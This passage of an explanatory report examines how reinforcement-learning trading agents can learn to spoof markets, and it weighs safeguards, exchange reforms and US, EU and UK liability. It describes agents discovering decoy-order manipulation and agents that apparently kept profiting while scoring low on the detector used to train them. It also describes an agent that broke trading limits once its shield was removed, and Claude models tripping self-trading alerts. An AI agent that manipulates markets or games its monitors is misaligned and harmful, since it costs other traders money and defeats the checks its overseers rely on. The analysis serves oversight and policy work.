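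The system covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would not have recorded Coscia's or Sarao's orders. Regulators receive the final corrected data about six days after the trades, which is soon enough for an investigation but too late to stop manipulation in progress.

The SEC and the exchanges have also been cutting back the CAT to save money and protect privacy. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the original 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

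- **Names:** In January 2026 the SEC ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still connect orders through the codes, but must ask brokers who the customers are.
- **Storage:** The exchanges may now delete all CAT data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. If a stock market case took almost five years to emerge, as Sarao's did, the CAT's record of the early orders could be gone.
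- **Customer codes:** The exchanges asked for comments on abolishing the codes, but did not formally propose it. The New York Stock Exchange had already told the SEC that it needed them. Without the codes, regulators would have to make many more separate requests to brokers to follow a trader from one to another.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The American Securities Association, a trade group that had called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the plan. Nasdaq and Cboe, which both run exchanges, want all exchanges to have equal access to the data, according to *SEC Proposes Taking Control of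 Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026). Without that access, an exchange would again be limited to its own records and could detect only part of a cross-market pattern. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027.

The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two firms could comply with clocks up to a tenth of a second apart. Coscia's software cancelled its large orders within a fraction of a second, so firms' timestamps might not show whether a trade came before or after a cancellation. An exchange's record of the sequence in which it processed messages is more reliable, but it covers only that exchange.

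### Algorithm identifiers and regulators' own AI

Since 2018, the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/580 has required trading venues' order records to identify the person or algorithm responsible for an investment decision, and the one responsible for executing it. These records can show whether the same program posted bids and sold against them, or whether one program posted the bids and an unrelated program at the same firm sold against them. But each venue keeps its own records for regulators to request, so investigators still have to combine records from different venues.

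Algorithm identifiers are also harder to interpret when agents learn. Training can change an agent's policy overnight while its program code stays the same. If the identifier also stays the same, orders from before and after the training will appear to come from the same algorithm.

Regulators have begun to use AI. Michael Selig, the CFTC's chairman, has announced that the agency is developing AI for market surveillance (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies using AI to monitor firms' financial exposures and communications. Monitoring exposures could reveal an outside contract that makes benchmark manipulation profitable. Monitoring communications helps catch people who discuss a scheme with colleagues or, like Coscia, ask a programmer to build it. A Q-learning agent that taught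 itself to spoof would leave no such messages, though its developers might have written to one another about its odd behaviour.

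## Constraining the agent and redesigning the market

A firm can discourage an agent from spoofing by removing the actions that spoofing requires, by reducing the reward for spoofing, or by making suspicious actions less likely when the agent chooses what to do. An exchange can change its rules so that misleading orders are less profitable for every trader. Byrd tested all three of the firm's options in the same simulated market, which makes them fairly easy to compare.

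### Taking actions away

Byrd's restricted agent, which earned $405 a day without spoofing, could not post or cancel limit orders, so its results don't show what happens when an agent can post bids but not withdraw them. Such an agent would have to buy if its decoy bids were filled, which would probably remove much of the profit from spoofing. But it would make a poor market maker, because it couldn't withdraw its bids when its price forecast fell.

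Deleting the cancel command may not even have this effect. Cartea and colleagues point out that a trader on Nasdaq can give a limit order an expiry time, after which it leaves the book without a cancellation message, so a developer would have to restrict short expiry times too.

Limiting order size is more precise. If the developer removes the two large orders from the model by Cartea and colleagues, the market maker can still buy when there are many sellers and sell afterwards. In the Amazon example, it would earn 0.62 cents over two steps instead of 0.68, so it would keep more than 90% of the profit while trading honestly.

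Recent designs for RL market makers differ a lot in how much they restrict the agent. The agent in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow* (2026) has six actions, which set its bid and ask relative to the current best prices. When its inventory reaches a fixed limit, the program removes the quote that could increase it further. The small set of actions also seems to make learning easier.

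*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) gives its agent much more freedom. The agent can submit market and limit orders of varying sizes at several price levels, and some of the simulated traders respond to volume imbalance. Such an agent can create an imbalance in the order book and may have a reason to, so its developer would need another safeguard.

### Penalising spoofing and reranking actions

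Byrd's other two methods leave the agent free to post and cancel bids. Both use his spoofing detector, which gives the agent's latest 20 messages to the exchange a score between 0 and 1.

The first method is reward shaping. When the agent closes a position at a profit, the program reduces its reward:

new reward = reward × (1 − detector score)

A sale that earns $100 after a suspicious sequence with a score of 0.9 counts as $10. Because the reward is smaller, Q-learning gradually lowers the value it assigns to the bids that led to the sale.

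Byrd's formula is meant to change which policy is best, but developers often use reward shaping just to speed up learning. Cheridito and Weiss use a version that leaves the best policy unchanged. It gives each state a number, Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Over a sequence of steps, the intermediate terms cancel, so no policy gains an advantage, and if spoofing was the best policy before, it still is.

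The other method, action reranking, leaves the rewards alone and changes the agent's choices. Before each decision, the program adds each possible action to the recent history and asks the detector to score the result. It then scales the action's value before applying Boltzmann exploration:

chance of choosing action a is proportional to e^[Q(s, a) × (1 − detector score with a added)]

Suppose posting a bid has a Q-value of 2 and doing nothing has a Q-value of 1. Without reranking, the agent posts the bid 73% of the time. If the detector gives the bid a score of 0.9 and doing nothing a score of 0, the bid's value falls to 0.2 and the agent posts it 31% of the time. Even with a score of 1, the agent would post the bid 27% of the time, because it can still choose an action whose value is zero. The formula also fails for actions with negative values, because it raises those values towards zero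 and so makes a losing action more likely if it looks like spoofing.

Reward shaping changes what the agent learns, so a firm could switch the detector off after training. Reranking has to stay on because spoofing may still have a high value in the agent's learned table.

Reward shaping can hurt honest traders because it reduces gains but not losses. Suppose a market maker gains $10 on half of its round trips and loses $9.50 on the other half, for an average profit of 25 cents. If the detector wrongly gives its ordinary quoting a score of 0.1, each gain counts as $9 and the average becomes a loss of 25 cents. The agent would learn to abandon a profitable, legitimate strategy. Market makers are especially vulnerable to this error because they earn thin margins and cancel most of their orders.

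### Did the guided agents stop manipulating?

Byrd compared the guided agents with his earlier traders. The losses below are daily averages for each of the nine slower order-book traders.

| Trader | Mean daily profit | Detector score | Loss per slower order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed policy | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Spoofing fixed policy | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Unguided learning agent | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
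| Guided by reward shaping | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Guided by reranking | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Both methods changed the agent's behaviour. The order-book traders lost almost 90% less than they did in the unguided agent's market, and the guided agents avoided the unguided agent's occasional catastrophic losses. The guided agents made about a third as much profit as the unguided agent did with bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, the unguided agent made $120,997.

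Byrd concludes that the guided agents remained profitable "without learning to spoof", but the other results make the claim about spoofing doubtful. The guided agents earned about forty times as much as the honest policy, and the slower order-book traders lost about fifty times as much as they did in the honest policy's market. Those losses were more than half of what the deliberate spoofing policy caused, even though the guided agents' detector scores were less than a tenth of that policy's.

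The spoofing the detector still recognised probably can't explain these profits. The reranked agent's score was 5.7% of the unguided agent's. If its profit from spoofing fell in the same proportion, spoofing brought in about $3,500 a day, and more than $18,000 a day came from something the detector didn't recognise.

That could be honest trading, since the guided agents could buy with limit orders, while the honest policy always paid the ask. But if a bid saves one cent a share and the agent buys 1,000 shares at a time, it would need 2,000 purchases a day, or one every 12 seconds, to save $20,000. Wider spreads or better timing would make this easier, so honest trading remains a possible explanation. A large enough honest bid can also mislead order-book traders, so their losses don't prove that the agents used decoys.

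The agents may instead have learned a form of spoofing with a different pattern of messages. The detector ignored order size, so it treated a bid for 2,500 shares the same as a bid for one. Byrd also used the same detector to train and judge the agents, so a low score was partly what he had trained them to produce. He acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector can identify.

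The penalty also worked by a fairly narrow margin. Multiplying the unguided agent's profit by one minus its average score gives about $15,100, compared with $18,500 for the agent guided by reward shaping. On these rough figures, if the detector had scored the unguided agent's trading below 0.70, the agent would have done better to keep spoofing.

Byrd's simulation logs could largely show whether the guided agents were still spoofing. They probably were if they often posted bids when they already held their maximum number of shares. It would be useful here too to hide the agents' bids from the order-book traders, and to score the agents with a detector that wasn't used in their training.

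Byrd recommends combining several detectors. Nandi and colleagues tested three together in their own simulator. An automated search found trading patterns that evaded the simulator's fixed conduct rules, but none that evaded all three detectors. But the combination falsely flagged a large, legitimate market maker in 23 of 100 sessions, compared with 15 for the best single detector. If a firm used such a combination to penalise an agent in training, the agent might learn to stop making markets.

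### Inventory penalties and hard limits

Many RL market makers already have a penalty for holding inventory, which their developers added to control risk. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that such a penalty can improve profits as well as limit inventory. In *An Impulse Control Approach to Market Making in a Hawkes LOB Market* (2025), an agent with an explicit penalty learned to quote symmetrically at the best prices, which resembles genuine market making. A different mathematical solution to the same problem produced unrealistic strategies.

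Balanced quoting is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. The market maker in the model by Cartea and colleagues also had an inventory penalty and still manipulated routinely. A decoy order changes inventory only if it is filled, so the penalty affects decoys only through the risk of a fill.

A hard limit works regardless of what the agent has learned. Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, built a "shield", a program that checks each order before it reaches the market and changes any that would break a rule. Their agent had to sell 100,000 shares in a day across two simulated exchanges. It could not exceed 10% of trading volume in any interval or sell too far below the market price. If it tried to sell 15% of the volume, the shield reduced the order to 10%.

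Over 100 simulated days, the shielded agent broke no rules, while an unshielded one broke them 1.7 times a day. The shielded agent's trading cost averaged 2.15 hundredths of a percent, against 2.05 for the unshielded agent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Tighter limits raised the cost, for example to about 3.5 hundredths of a percent with a 5% volume cap.

When the researchers turned the shield off partway through a run, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, even though it had been penalized in training for breaking the rules. The penalties had not taught it to stay within the limit without the shield. A reranked spoofing agent could fail in the same way if somebody disconnected its detector.

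Borjigin and He did not test spoofing. Their agent could only sell, so it couldn't post fake bids. Extending the shield to spoofing would be difficult because it works best on rules that a program can check one order at a time. A ban on selling while a large bid is open would stop many spoofs, but it would also stop a market maker from quoting on both sides.

### Limits on displayed orders

One compromise is to cap the total number of shares an agent can display on one side of the book. Nandi and colleagues compared this cap with a limit on the size of single orders, which rejected an order of 60 units but allowed six orders of 10 at the same price. The total cap closes that loophole by counting the orders together.

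The volume imbalance formula shows how tight the cap needs to be. Suppose the queues at the best bid and best ask are equal, and the agent adds a bid m times as large as either one. The imbalance becomes

m / (m + 2)

With m = 2 it is 0.5, well into the buy-heavy range. With m = 1 it is exactly 1/3, so the book still counts as neutral. If the book is already sell-heavy, a bid of twice the average queue can't make it buy-heavy by itself, but other traders might react by adding bids.

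Nandi and colleagues measured how much a strategy gained because prices responded to its displayed orders. A cap of twice the typical queue reduced the largest gain their searches found by about 37% to 44%, and a cap equal to the queue reduced it by 59% to 67%. These figures are approximate because they compare the best results of separate searches. If only orders near the best price affected other traders, the looser cap reduced the largest gain by 0% to 24%.

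The stricter cap was much worse for honest traders:

| Honest trader | Cap of twice the typical queue | Cap equal to the typical queue |
|---|---|---|
| Programs buying a fixed quantity | Almost no effect | Filled 8 to 20 percentage points less of their orders |
| Small market maker | Almost no effect | No effect |
| Large market maker | Slightly more volume, about 19% less margin per unit | Almost unable to trade |
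| Patient market maker with large quotes | 31% less volume, no clear change in profit | Almost unable to trade |

The researchers also tried a limit on cancellations, which blocked new orders when an account had cancelled more than 90% of its recent ones. Together with the looser cap, this limit reduced the large market maker's volume by 9%. It could do far more damage in real markets, since honest traders in Apple shares have to cancel nearly all the volume they post.

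### Testing an agent, and switching it off

Before deploying an agent, a firm can compare its results in two simulated markets, one that reacts to its orders and one that doesn't, as Nandi and colleagues did with their strategies. But an agent that does better in the reactive market isn't necessarily manipulating it. In their tests, the patient market maker gained more from the price response than any strategy their search found. The firm therefore also needs to compare the agent with honest strategies and check which orders it posted and cancelled.

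Testers also have to vary market conditions. Strategies that set off no alerts on calm simulated prices set them off in 16 to 23 of 30 periods when the researchers used real price movements and removed the order limits. An agent could likewise behave well in a calm test and then discover a harmful strategy during a volatile week.

A clean record can also be meaningless, because if a limit stops the agent from ever displaying enough shares to trigger an alert, there will be no alerts however well or badly the detector works. In the sessions with Claude models, the controls removed the self-trading alerts simply by rejecting the orders that would have triggered them. The controls also reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's two-sided trading by about 15%, mostly because of a limit on how many prices it could quote. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts, but it made Claude Haiku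 5.5 trade less without clearly improving its behaviour.

If an agent behaves badly after deployment, a kill switch can cancel its orders and stop it from trading. A switch triggered by losses would usually miss a successful spoofer, which loses the most when other traders fill its fake bids. A better trigger would combine the agent's detector score with evidence that it keeps selling while its own large bids are open. A firm might also have to use the switch cautiously, because an agent that suddenly stops making markets leaves other traders with fewer orders to trade against.

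### Fees for cancelled orders

Exchanges can reduce the profit from spoofing even if some firms take no precautions. Charging for cancellations seems the most direct way, because a spoofer has to cancel its decoy orders. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) cites economists who support such fees and others who warn that the fees could discourage market makers and slow a market's recovery from a crash.

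The Amazon figures show how hard it is to set the fee. In the model, the false signal adds 0.06 cents to the expected profit on each share the trader tries to sell, or six cents for 100 shares. If the decoy is 600 shares, a fee of 0.01 cents per cancelled share would eliminate that gain.

That tiny fee would be expensive for market makers. In the April 2023 data from Cartea and colleagues, traders cancelled about 620 shares of Amazon buy orders a second when the book was neutral, while market orders to sell filled about 18, so about 34 shares were cancelled for every share bought. At 0.01 cents each, the cancellations would cost 0.34 cents per share bought, more than half of the 0.6 cents a market maker earns from buying at the bid. Market makers would have to widen their spreads or update their quotes less often.

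Charging per message instead would be worse, because a spoofer can post one large order while a market maker revises many small ones. Byrd's agent paid a small charge for every message and still learned to spoof. An exchange would also have to charge for orders that expire, or traders could avoid the fee by setting short expiry times.

### Minimum resting times

An exchange could instead require every limit order to stay in the book for a minimum time. A decoy would then be more likely to trade before its owner could withdraw it. Cartea and colleagues estimated how quickly this risk grows for one share added to the back of the queue at the best bid in a sell-heavy book.

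| Time in the book | Chance of a fill, Amazon | Chance of a fill, Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 9% | 2% |
| 1 second | 18% | 4% |
| 5 seconds | 56% | 19% |

The risk is lower for a decoy a few ticks from the best price, where Sarao put his orders. A resting time also wouldn't deter the market maker in the five-second Amazon example, because it is better off when its large order trades.

A simulation by Gu and colleagues gives a rough idea of how slowing a trader that wants to avoid fills affects its profits. The slowed spoofer earned about 26% less than the faster version in the most liquid market but only 11% less in the least liquid one. Spoofing remained profitable. A rule that slowed every trader could have different effects.

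A minimum order lifetime would prevent honest traders from promptly withdrawing outdated quotes. A $100 share with a daily volatility of 2% typically moves about 0.9 cents in half a second, more than the 0.6 cents a market maker earns on an Amazon fill. Wang and colleagues cite research that found a median lifetime of less than one second for Nasdaq limit orders, so a one-second minimum would affect more than half of all orders. Market makers would probably respond with wider spreads and smaller quotes, and smaller quotes would make the order book easier for a manipulator to unbalance.

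### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Frequent batch auctions replace continuous trading with a series of auctions, perhaps several a second. The exchange collects orders during each interval and then matches them at one price. If it keeps the orders secret until the auction, nobody can react to a decoy order during the interval. A large decoy bid that remains when the auction closes may also be executed.

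The protection depends on what the exchange publishes. If it shows a provisional price before each auction, a spoofer can place orders to move that price and cancel them just before the close. If unfilled orders carry over and remain visible, a bid below the auction price can mislead traders in the next round. Full secrecy would avoid both problems, but market makers would have to quote without seeing current demand. They would also have to wait for the next auction to trade, while prices on other exchanges kept moving.

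A speed bump delays incoming messages, usually by less than a thousandth of a second. This could hurt a spoofer that relies on cancelling its decoy order just before someone trades with it. Byrd's agent could react in 33 nanoseconds, so even a short delay would remove much of its advantage. The delay would barely affect a strategy like the Amazon example, which unfolds over several seconds.

The exchange also has to decide whether to delay cancellations. Delaying them keeps honest market makers from quickly withdrawing outdated quotes, but exempting them makes it easier for spoofers to cancel orders before they are filled. The learning agents in the experiments by Byrd and by Gu and colleagues traded in continuous markets without speed bumps, so the case for either reform rests on reasoning about how it works rather than on evidence that it stops an agent from learning to spoof.

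### Hiding part of the order book

Wang and colleagues' cloaking mechanism hides a fixed number of price levels on each side of the book, starting with the best prices. In the example book from the introduction, hiding one level would conceal the orders at $10.00 and $10.01, so the public would see only bids at $9.99 and below and offers at $10.02 and above. A decoy at $10.00 would be invisible, so a spoofer would have to post it at a lower price, where it has less influence on what others are willing to pay.

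Wang and colleagues tested this with 64 background traders and one trader who could choose whether to spoof. The background traders could choose among nine strategies that ignored past orders and four that learned from the visible part of the order book. They looked for equilibria with zero, one, two or four levels of the book hidden, in three markets that differed in how much the asset's value fluctuated and how accurately traders could observe it.

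Cloaking reduced both the spoofer's profit and the price distortion from spoofing. It made spoofing less common in equilibrium in most settings and eliminated it in some. When the asset's value fluctuated little or moderately, hiding one or two price levels of the order book left the background traders better off overall than in an ordinary market with a spoofer.

Hiding levels of the order book also takes useful information away from traders. With four hidden levels, far fewer traders found it worthwhile to learn from the book. In the market with the largest fluctuations, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because orders were often out of date by the time traders could see them. This simulation had no market makers, but real ones would face a similar problem, because without the best quotes they can't tell exactly what prices their competitors are quoting or how long the queue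 is.

A spoofer could try to discover the hidden prices by submitting small test orders and watching which became visible. Wang and colleagues found that a spoofer moving its test price in one-tick steps needed between five and nineteen attempts at a time to improve its profit. Larger steps required fewer attempts but led to more unwanted trades. Cancelling so many orders would also make the spoofer easier to detect. The researchers tested only scripted agents, so a learning agent might find a better method.

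Exchanges can leave the order book visible if traders learn to read it more carefully. In 2021, Wang, Hoang and colleagues proposed two changes to traders that learn from past orders. One version ignores orders at the prices where decoys are most likely. The other uses the full book but corrects its own price for the bias that decoys can cause. Both versions may also discount genuine orders, a trade-off similar to that of cloaking, but each firm can decide for itself whether to accept it.

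### Deeper liquidity

A decoy has less influence when many genuine orders are waiting near the asset's value. Gu and colleagues tested this with a market maker that posted eight orders on each side. They varied the distance between the asset's estimated value and the nearest orders, and the gaps between orders. For each of the nine combinations, they searched for the spoofer's most profitable selling price, which the table gives in ticks above the estimated value.

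| Distance between the market maker's best bid and ask | 10 ticks between orders | 50 ticks between orders | 100 ticks between orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 64 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 256 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

The spoofer had to sell often and at low prices in the most liquid market, much like an ordinary trader, but in the least liquid market it could raise the price substantially and wait for a buyer to pay it. The traders who learned from the order book also lost considerably more when liquidity was low.

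The market maker's offers undercut the spoofer and also make the learning traders more confident that a low bid will succeed. In the earlier example, a decoy reduced a buyer's estimated chance of trading from 75% to 3%. If the market maker's repeated offers add 80 units for sale at or below the buyer's price, the estimate becomes 86/288, or 30%, and the buyer has much less reason to raise its bid.

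However, the simulated market maker always quoted around the asset's estimated value and ignored the order book. Real market makers use the book to predict prices. If a decoy convinced them the price was about to rise, they would raise or cancel their offers when those offers were needed. The simulation therefore probably overstates the protection real market makers provide.

Liquidity can also help a manipulator trade, which is why Martínez-Miranda and colleagues considered it favourable to spoofing, according to Gu and colleagues. Evidence from real markets is mixed too. Cartea and colleagues cite findings that spoofers in Korea tended to target smaller companies, while those in Taiwan's futures market preferred heavily traded products.

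An exchange can encourage deeper quotes by paying market makers or requiring them to quote a minimum quantity. Both approaches cost money, because market makers with larger orders near the best price lose more when the price moves against them. But neither requires honest traders to cancel orders less often or trade with less information, so deeper liquidity is one of the least harmful remedies if the exchange can afford it.

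### Manipulation through real trades

Most of these market changes do little against an agent that manipulates prices by buying and selling, because it has no decoy orders to cancel or hide, and a longer resting time doesn't affect its market orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues call for careful reward design and regulatory safeguards to prevent learning algorithms from manipulating markets unintentionally.

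A cap on trading speed, like the one in Borjigin and He's shield, would help somewhat. In the round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues model, the agent buys slowly over 20 steps and sells 1.41 units in the last one. If a cap limited that sale to a tenth of that size, the agent could shrink its purchases in proportion and still make about a sixth of the original profit. The cap would also slow an honest fund that needed to sell quickly.

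Benchmark manipulation is easier to address because its profit depends on a published formula. A benchmark provider can make manipulation more expensive by including more trades in the average, as in the earlier comparison of 20 and 100 trades, but a benchmark that covers a longer period follows the current price less closely. A firm can also exclude the outside contract from the agent's reward.

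## Who is liable when no one intended the manipulation, and what firms must do beforehand

A firm that takes none of these precautions has not necessarily broken the law when its agent starts to spoof. Suppose a firm trains an agent with RL, rewards it only for profit and lets it trade. The agent learns to post large bids, sell to the buyers they attract and then cancel the bids. Nobody at the firm asked for this or noticed it. Prosecutors would struggle to convict anyone under the main US ban on spoofing, which requires intent. A European regulator could fine the firm without proving that anyone meant to deceive, because the European definition of manipulation depends mostly on the effect of the orders.

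### The US ban on spoofing in futures

The Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures and other derivatives, has prohibited spoofing since 2010. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or ...". Coscia argued on appeal that this definition was too vague to be constitutional. He pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and he saw no tangible way to tell his intentions from theirs.

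Writing for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), Judge Ripple rejected the argument. An honest trader cancels an order because of something that happens after posting it, while a spoofer already intends to cancel when posting it. Prosecutors must prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, but they can use circumstantial evidence. They had plenty against Coscia, but some of it would be missing for the self-taught agent.

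| Evidence against Coscia | What investigators might find at the firm |
|---|---|
| His programmer testified that he wanted the program to act "like a decoy" | An instruction to maximise profit |
| The program cancelled large orders after a set time, after a partial fill, or once the small order had traded | A policy that does much the same, though nobody wrote the rule |
| On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones | Possibly a similar gap |
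| Only 0.57% of his large orders lasted more than a second, against 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders | Possibly a similar gap |
| His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, against 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders | Possibly a similar ratio |

The firm's trading statistics could look as incriminating as Coscia's, but they can't show what a person intended if no person chose the behaviour. The court used Coscia's statistics as evidence of his intent, and they matched the instructions he gave his programmer.

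Arguing that the agent intended to cancel wouldn't help much, because the Act applies to persons. A company counts as a person, and the Act holds it responsible for what people do while working for it, but a program is not a legal person, so its intention can't be attributed to the company.

Some learned manipulation might fall outside the ban even if a human had planned it. In the five-second Amazon example, the market maker is better off if its large bid trades. A futures trader using the same strategy would welcome a partial fill. The CFTC's guidance on the ban, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), gives the example of a trader who intends to cancel an entire order, and adds that a partial fill would not excuse that trader. The futures trader doesn't fit this example, so a prosecutor would have to argue that intending to cancel most of an order is enough to violate the ban.

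### Recklessness and knowledge

Developers who had good reason to suspect that their agent would spoof, but ignored it, might be reckless. US law calls conduct reckless if it departs so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. But according to the CFTC, recklessness is not enough to establish spoofing.

The Act also prohibits intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange determines the settlement price. The CFTC applies this prohibition to orders that never trade if they send false signals. A reckless firm could therefore face this charge if its agent posted a decoy order just before the close, but not if it posted the same order at noon. The provision could also cover an agent that learned to move a benchmark by trading heavily at the close. Ordinary carelessness is not enough for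 liability, either during the closing period or at other times.

The CFTC's best option against the firm is probably a broader rule, adopted in 2011, that prohibits using manipulative or deceptive devices intentionally or recklessly. The CFTC would have to show that people at the firm were reckless about the danger of misleading other traders, for example because they trained the agent in a reactive simulator, gave it large orders and never checked what it did with them. Recklessness becomes easier to prove as research accumulates, because a firm could plausibly have been unaware of the risk in 2015, but not after regulators and academics had spent years describing it.

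Liability can also depend on what the firm learns after deployment. Suppose the agent starts spoofing in March, the surveillance system raises alerts in May, and in June a manager reviews the pattern and leaves the agent running because it makes money. A prosecutor could reasonably call that intent, because from then on the manager knows the agent will post large bids and cancel them, and has chosen to let it continue.

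This gives firms an incentive not to examine their algorithms closely. Criminal law limits this incentive by treating people who deliberately avoid confirming a strong suspicion as if they knew the truth. But that doctrine doesn't cover a firm that never became suspicious because it checked so little.

### If the agent trades shares

For shares, Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits a series of transactions that moves a price or creates the appearance of active trading, if the purpose is to induce others to trade. Section 10(b) of the Act covers manipulative and deceptive devices more generally and requires scienter, which federal appeals courts have held can include recklessness.

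Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article by four of the firm's lawyers on how section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute might apply. The lawyers say a key challenge for regulators is proving intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern by itself.

The SEC could also use Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on the purchaser of a security. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the SEC can enforce this provision by showing negligence, without proving intent. The agent in the example sells shares to people its own bids have misled, so the provision fits fairly well. The SEC would still have to persuade a court that the bids operated as a fraud and that a careful firm would have prevented them. If the agent instead posted fake sell orders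 so that it could buy shares cheaply, the people it misled would be sellers, whom the provision doesn't mention.

*Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, by Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, describes a sharp split among federal appeals courts over whether trading alone can ever count as illegal manipulation. A firm whose agent learned to pump and dump using only real purchases and sales could therefore argue, in some courts, that there was no manipulation, whatever anyone had intended.

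### Europe looks at the effect

By contrast, Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation to include placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. It specifically covers algorithmic strategies and the cancellation of orders.

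To hold the firm liable under this rule, a regulator would have to show that the agent placed the orders on the firm's behalf and that the orders were likely to mislead. It wouldn't have to identify anyone who wanted to mislead, or any trader who was misled. The firm could escape liability by proving both that it had legitimate reasons for the orders and that they conformed to a market practice the regulator had formally accepted, but no regulator is likely to accept decoy orders as a market practice.

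Article 12 does consider knowledge in some other situations. Spreading false information counts as manipulation if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. If an agent wrote misleading social media posts, as the one in Byrd's experiment did, the question would therefore be whether its owner should have known they were false. The same test applies to feeding false data into a benchmark. But the article also covers "any other behaviour which manipulates the calculation of a benchmark", without mentioning knowledge, and this could include an agent's trades if they moved the benchmark.

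The regulation also extends liability to individuals who take part in the decision to carry out the activity for the company. This rule would be easy to apply in Coscia's case. With a self-taught agent, nobody decided to post the decoys, so a regulator would probably have to focus on whoever approved the agent for use. It is far from clear whether approving an agent amounts to deciding on everything it later learns to do.

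The UK kept the regulation, with small changes, when it left the EU. *MAR 1 Market Abuse*, guidance from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), confirms that a person can commit market abuse without intending to. Intention still matters when the FCA considers whether a trader had a legitimate reason, and it counts against the trader if the purpose was to induce others to trade or to create a misleading impression. The firm could reply that it only wanted to make a profit, which the guidance accepts as normal. That reply shouldn't succeed by itself, because the firm has to establish a legitimate reason, and the lack of a bad one is not enough.

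The following table compares likely outcomes as the firm's people become less blameworthy, assuming the agent spoofed in a way the US ban covers.

| What people at the firm knew | US spoofing ban | US fraud rules that include recklessness | EU and UK civil rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| They asked for a decoy | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| They saw the agent spoof in tests and used it anyway | Probably liable | Probably liable | Liable |
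| They ignored obvious warnings | Probably not liable | Possibly liable | Liable if the orders were likely to mislead |
| They tested carefully and missed it | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if the orders were likely to mislead |

Criminal conviction is harder in Europe too when no one intended the manipulation. EU law requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation when it is intentional, and the UK's criminal offence of creating a misleading impression also depends on the person's state of mind. The US and Europe therefore differ mainly on civil penalties.

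### Proposals to rely less on intent

The legal scholars Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman argue that the law should define manipulation by conduct. They also want regulators to shift towards oversight before trading begins and to use brokers as gatekeepers. A conduct-based definition would make the firm in the example liable even if no one there intended to manipulate the market. Earlier oversight would require someone to check for spoofing before other traders lost money.

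Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) see a problem with causation as well as intent. When an agent is a "black box", meaning that people can't readily explain its decisions, a regulator may be unable to trace a harmful order back to a human choice. The cause could be the reward, the simulator, the training data or the latest update, and several people may have worked on each. Rules like Article 12 partly avoid this problem in cases against the company, because it is responsible for all of these, but not in cases against individuals.

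The legal scholar Gregory Scopino has proposed holding firms liable through their duty to supervise. A CFTC rule requires registered firms to supervise diligently how their staff and agents handle trading accounts, and the regulator can enforce it without proving that anyone intended to manipulate. Investigators would check whether the firm had sensible procedures for monitoring its program and whether people followed them, which is much easier to establish from documents than a state of mind.

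This fits the example well but leaves gaps. Many firms that trade only their own money don't have to register with the CFTC, and those firms are the most likely to build such an agent. And because the penalty would be for poor supervision, a firm that supervised properly but still missed the spoofing would owe nothing.

How much intent should matter depends on why spoofing is wrong. Cartea and colleagues summarise a theory from Fox, Glosten and Guan, who argue that traders treat an imbalance in the order book as news. If a large offer appears at the best ask without matching bids, traders react as though something bad has happened to the asset. A spoofer exploits this by creating a false imbalance. If the harm is that this misleads other traders, those who act on the signal lose the same amount whether a person planned it or a program discovered it. Intent is then a good reason to punish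 someone more severely, but a poor test of whether regulators should intervene.

### The case of the honest market maker

One objection to a law without an intent requirement is that it would punish traders for honest cancellations. Trade associations made a similar argument before the CFTC issued its guidance. The FIA, for example, warned that without a requirement of manipulative intent, regulators could not objectively distinguish the prohibited conduct from much legitimate trading. The CFTC declined to add that requirement, because the Act requires only an intent to cancel.

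Suppose a market maker owes shares and wants to buy them back, so it bids for 700 at $10.00 while offering only 100 at $10.01. Somebody buys the 100 shares. Half a second later the company announces poor sales, so the market maker cancels its bid. On the public feed, these orders look exactly like the spoof in the introduction.

A crude conduct rule would punish the market maker for reacting sensibly to the news. Suppose the rule prohibited traders from selling shares and then, within a second, cancelling a bid more than five times as large. The market maker would break the rule by cancelling its bid. It could comply by leaving the bid open, but it would then risk buying 700 shares at an outdated price.

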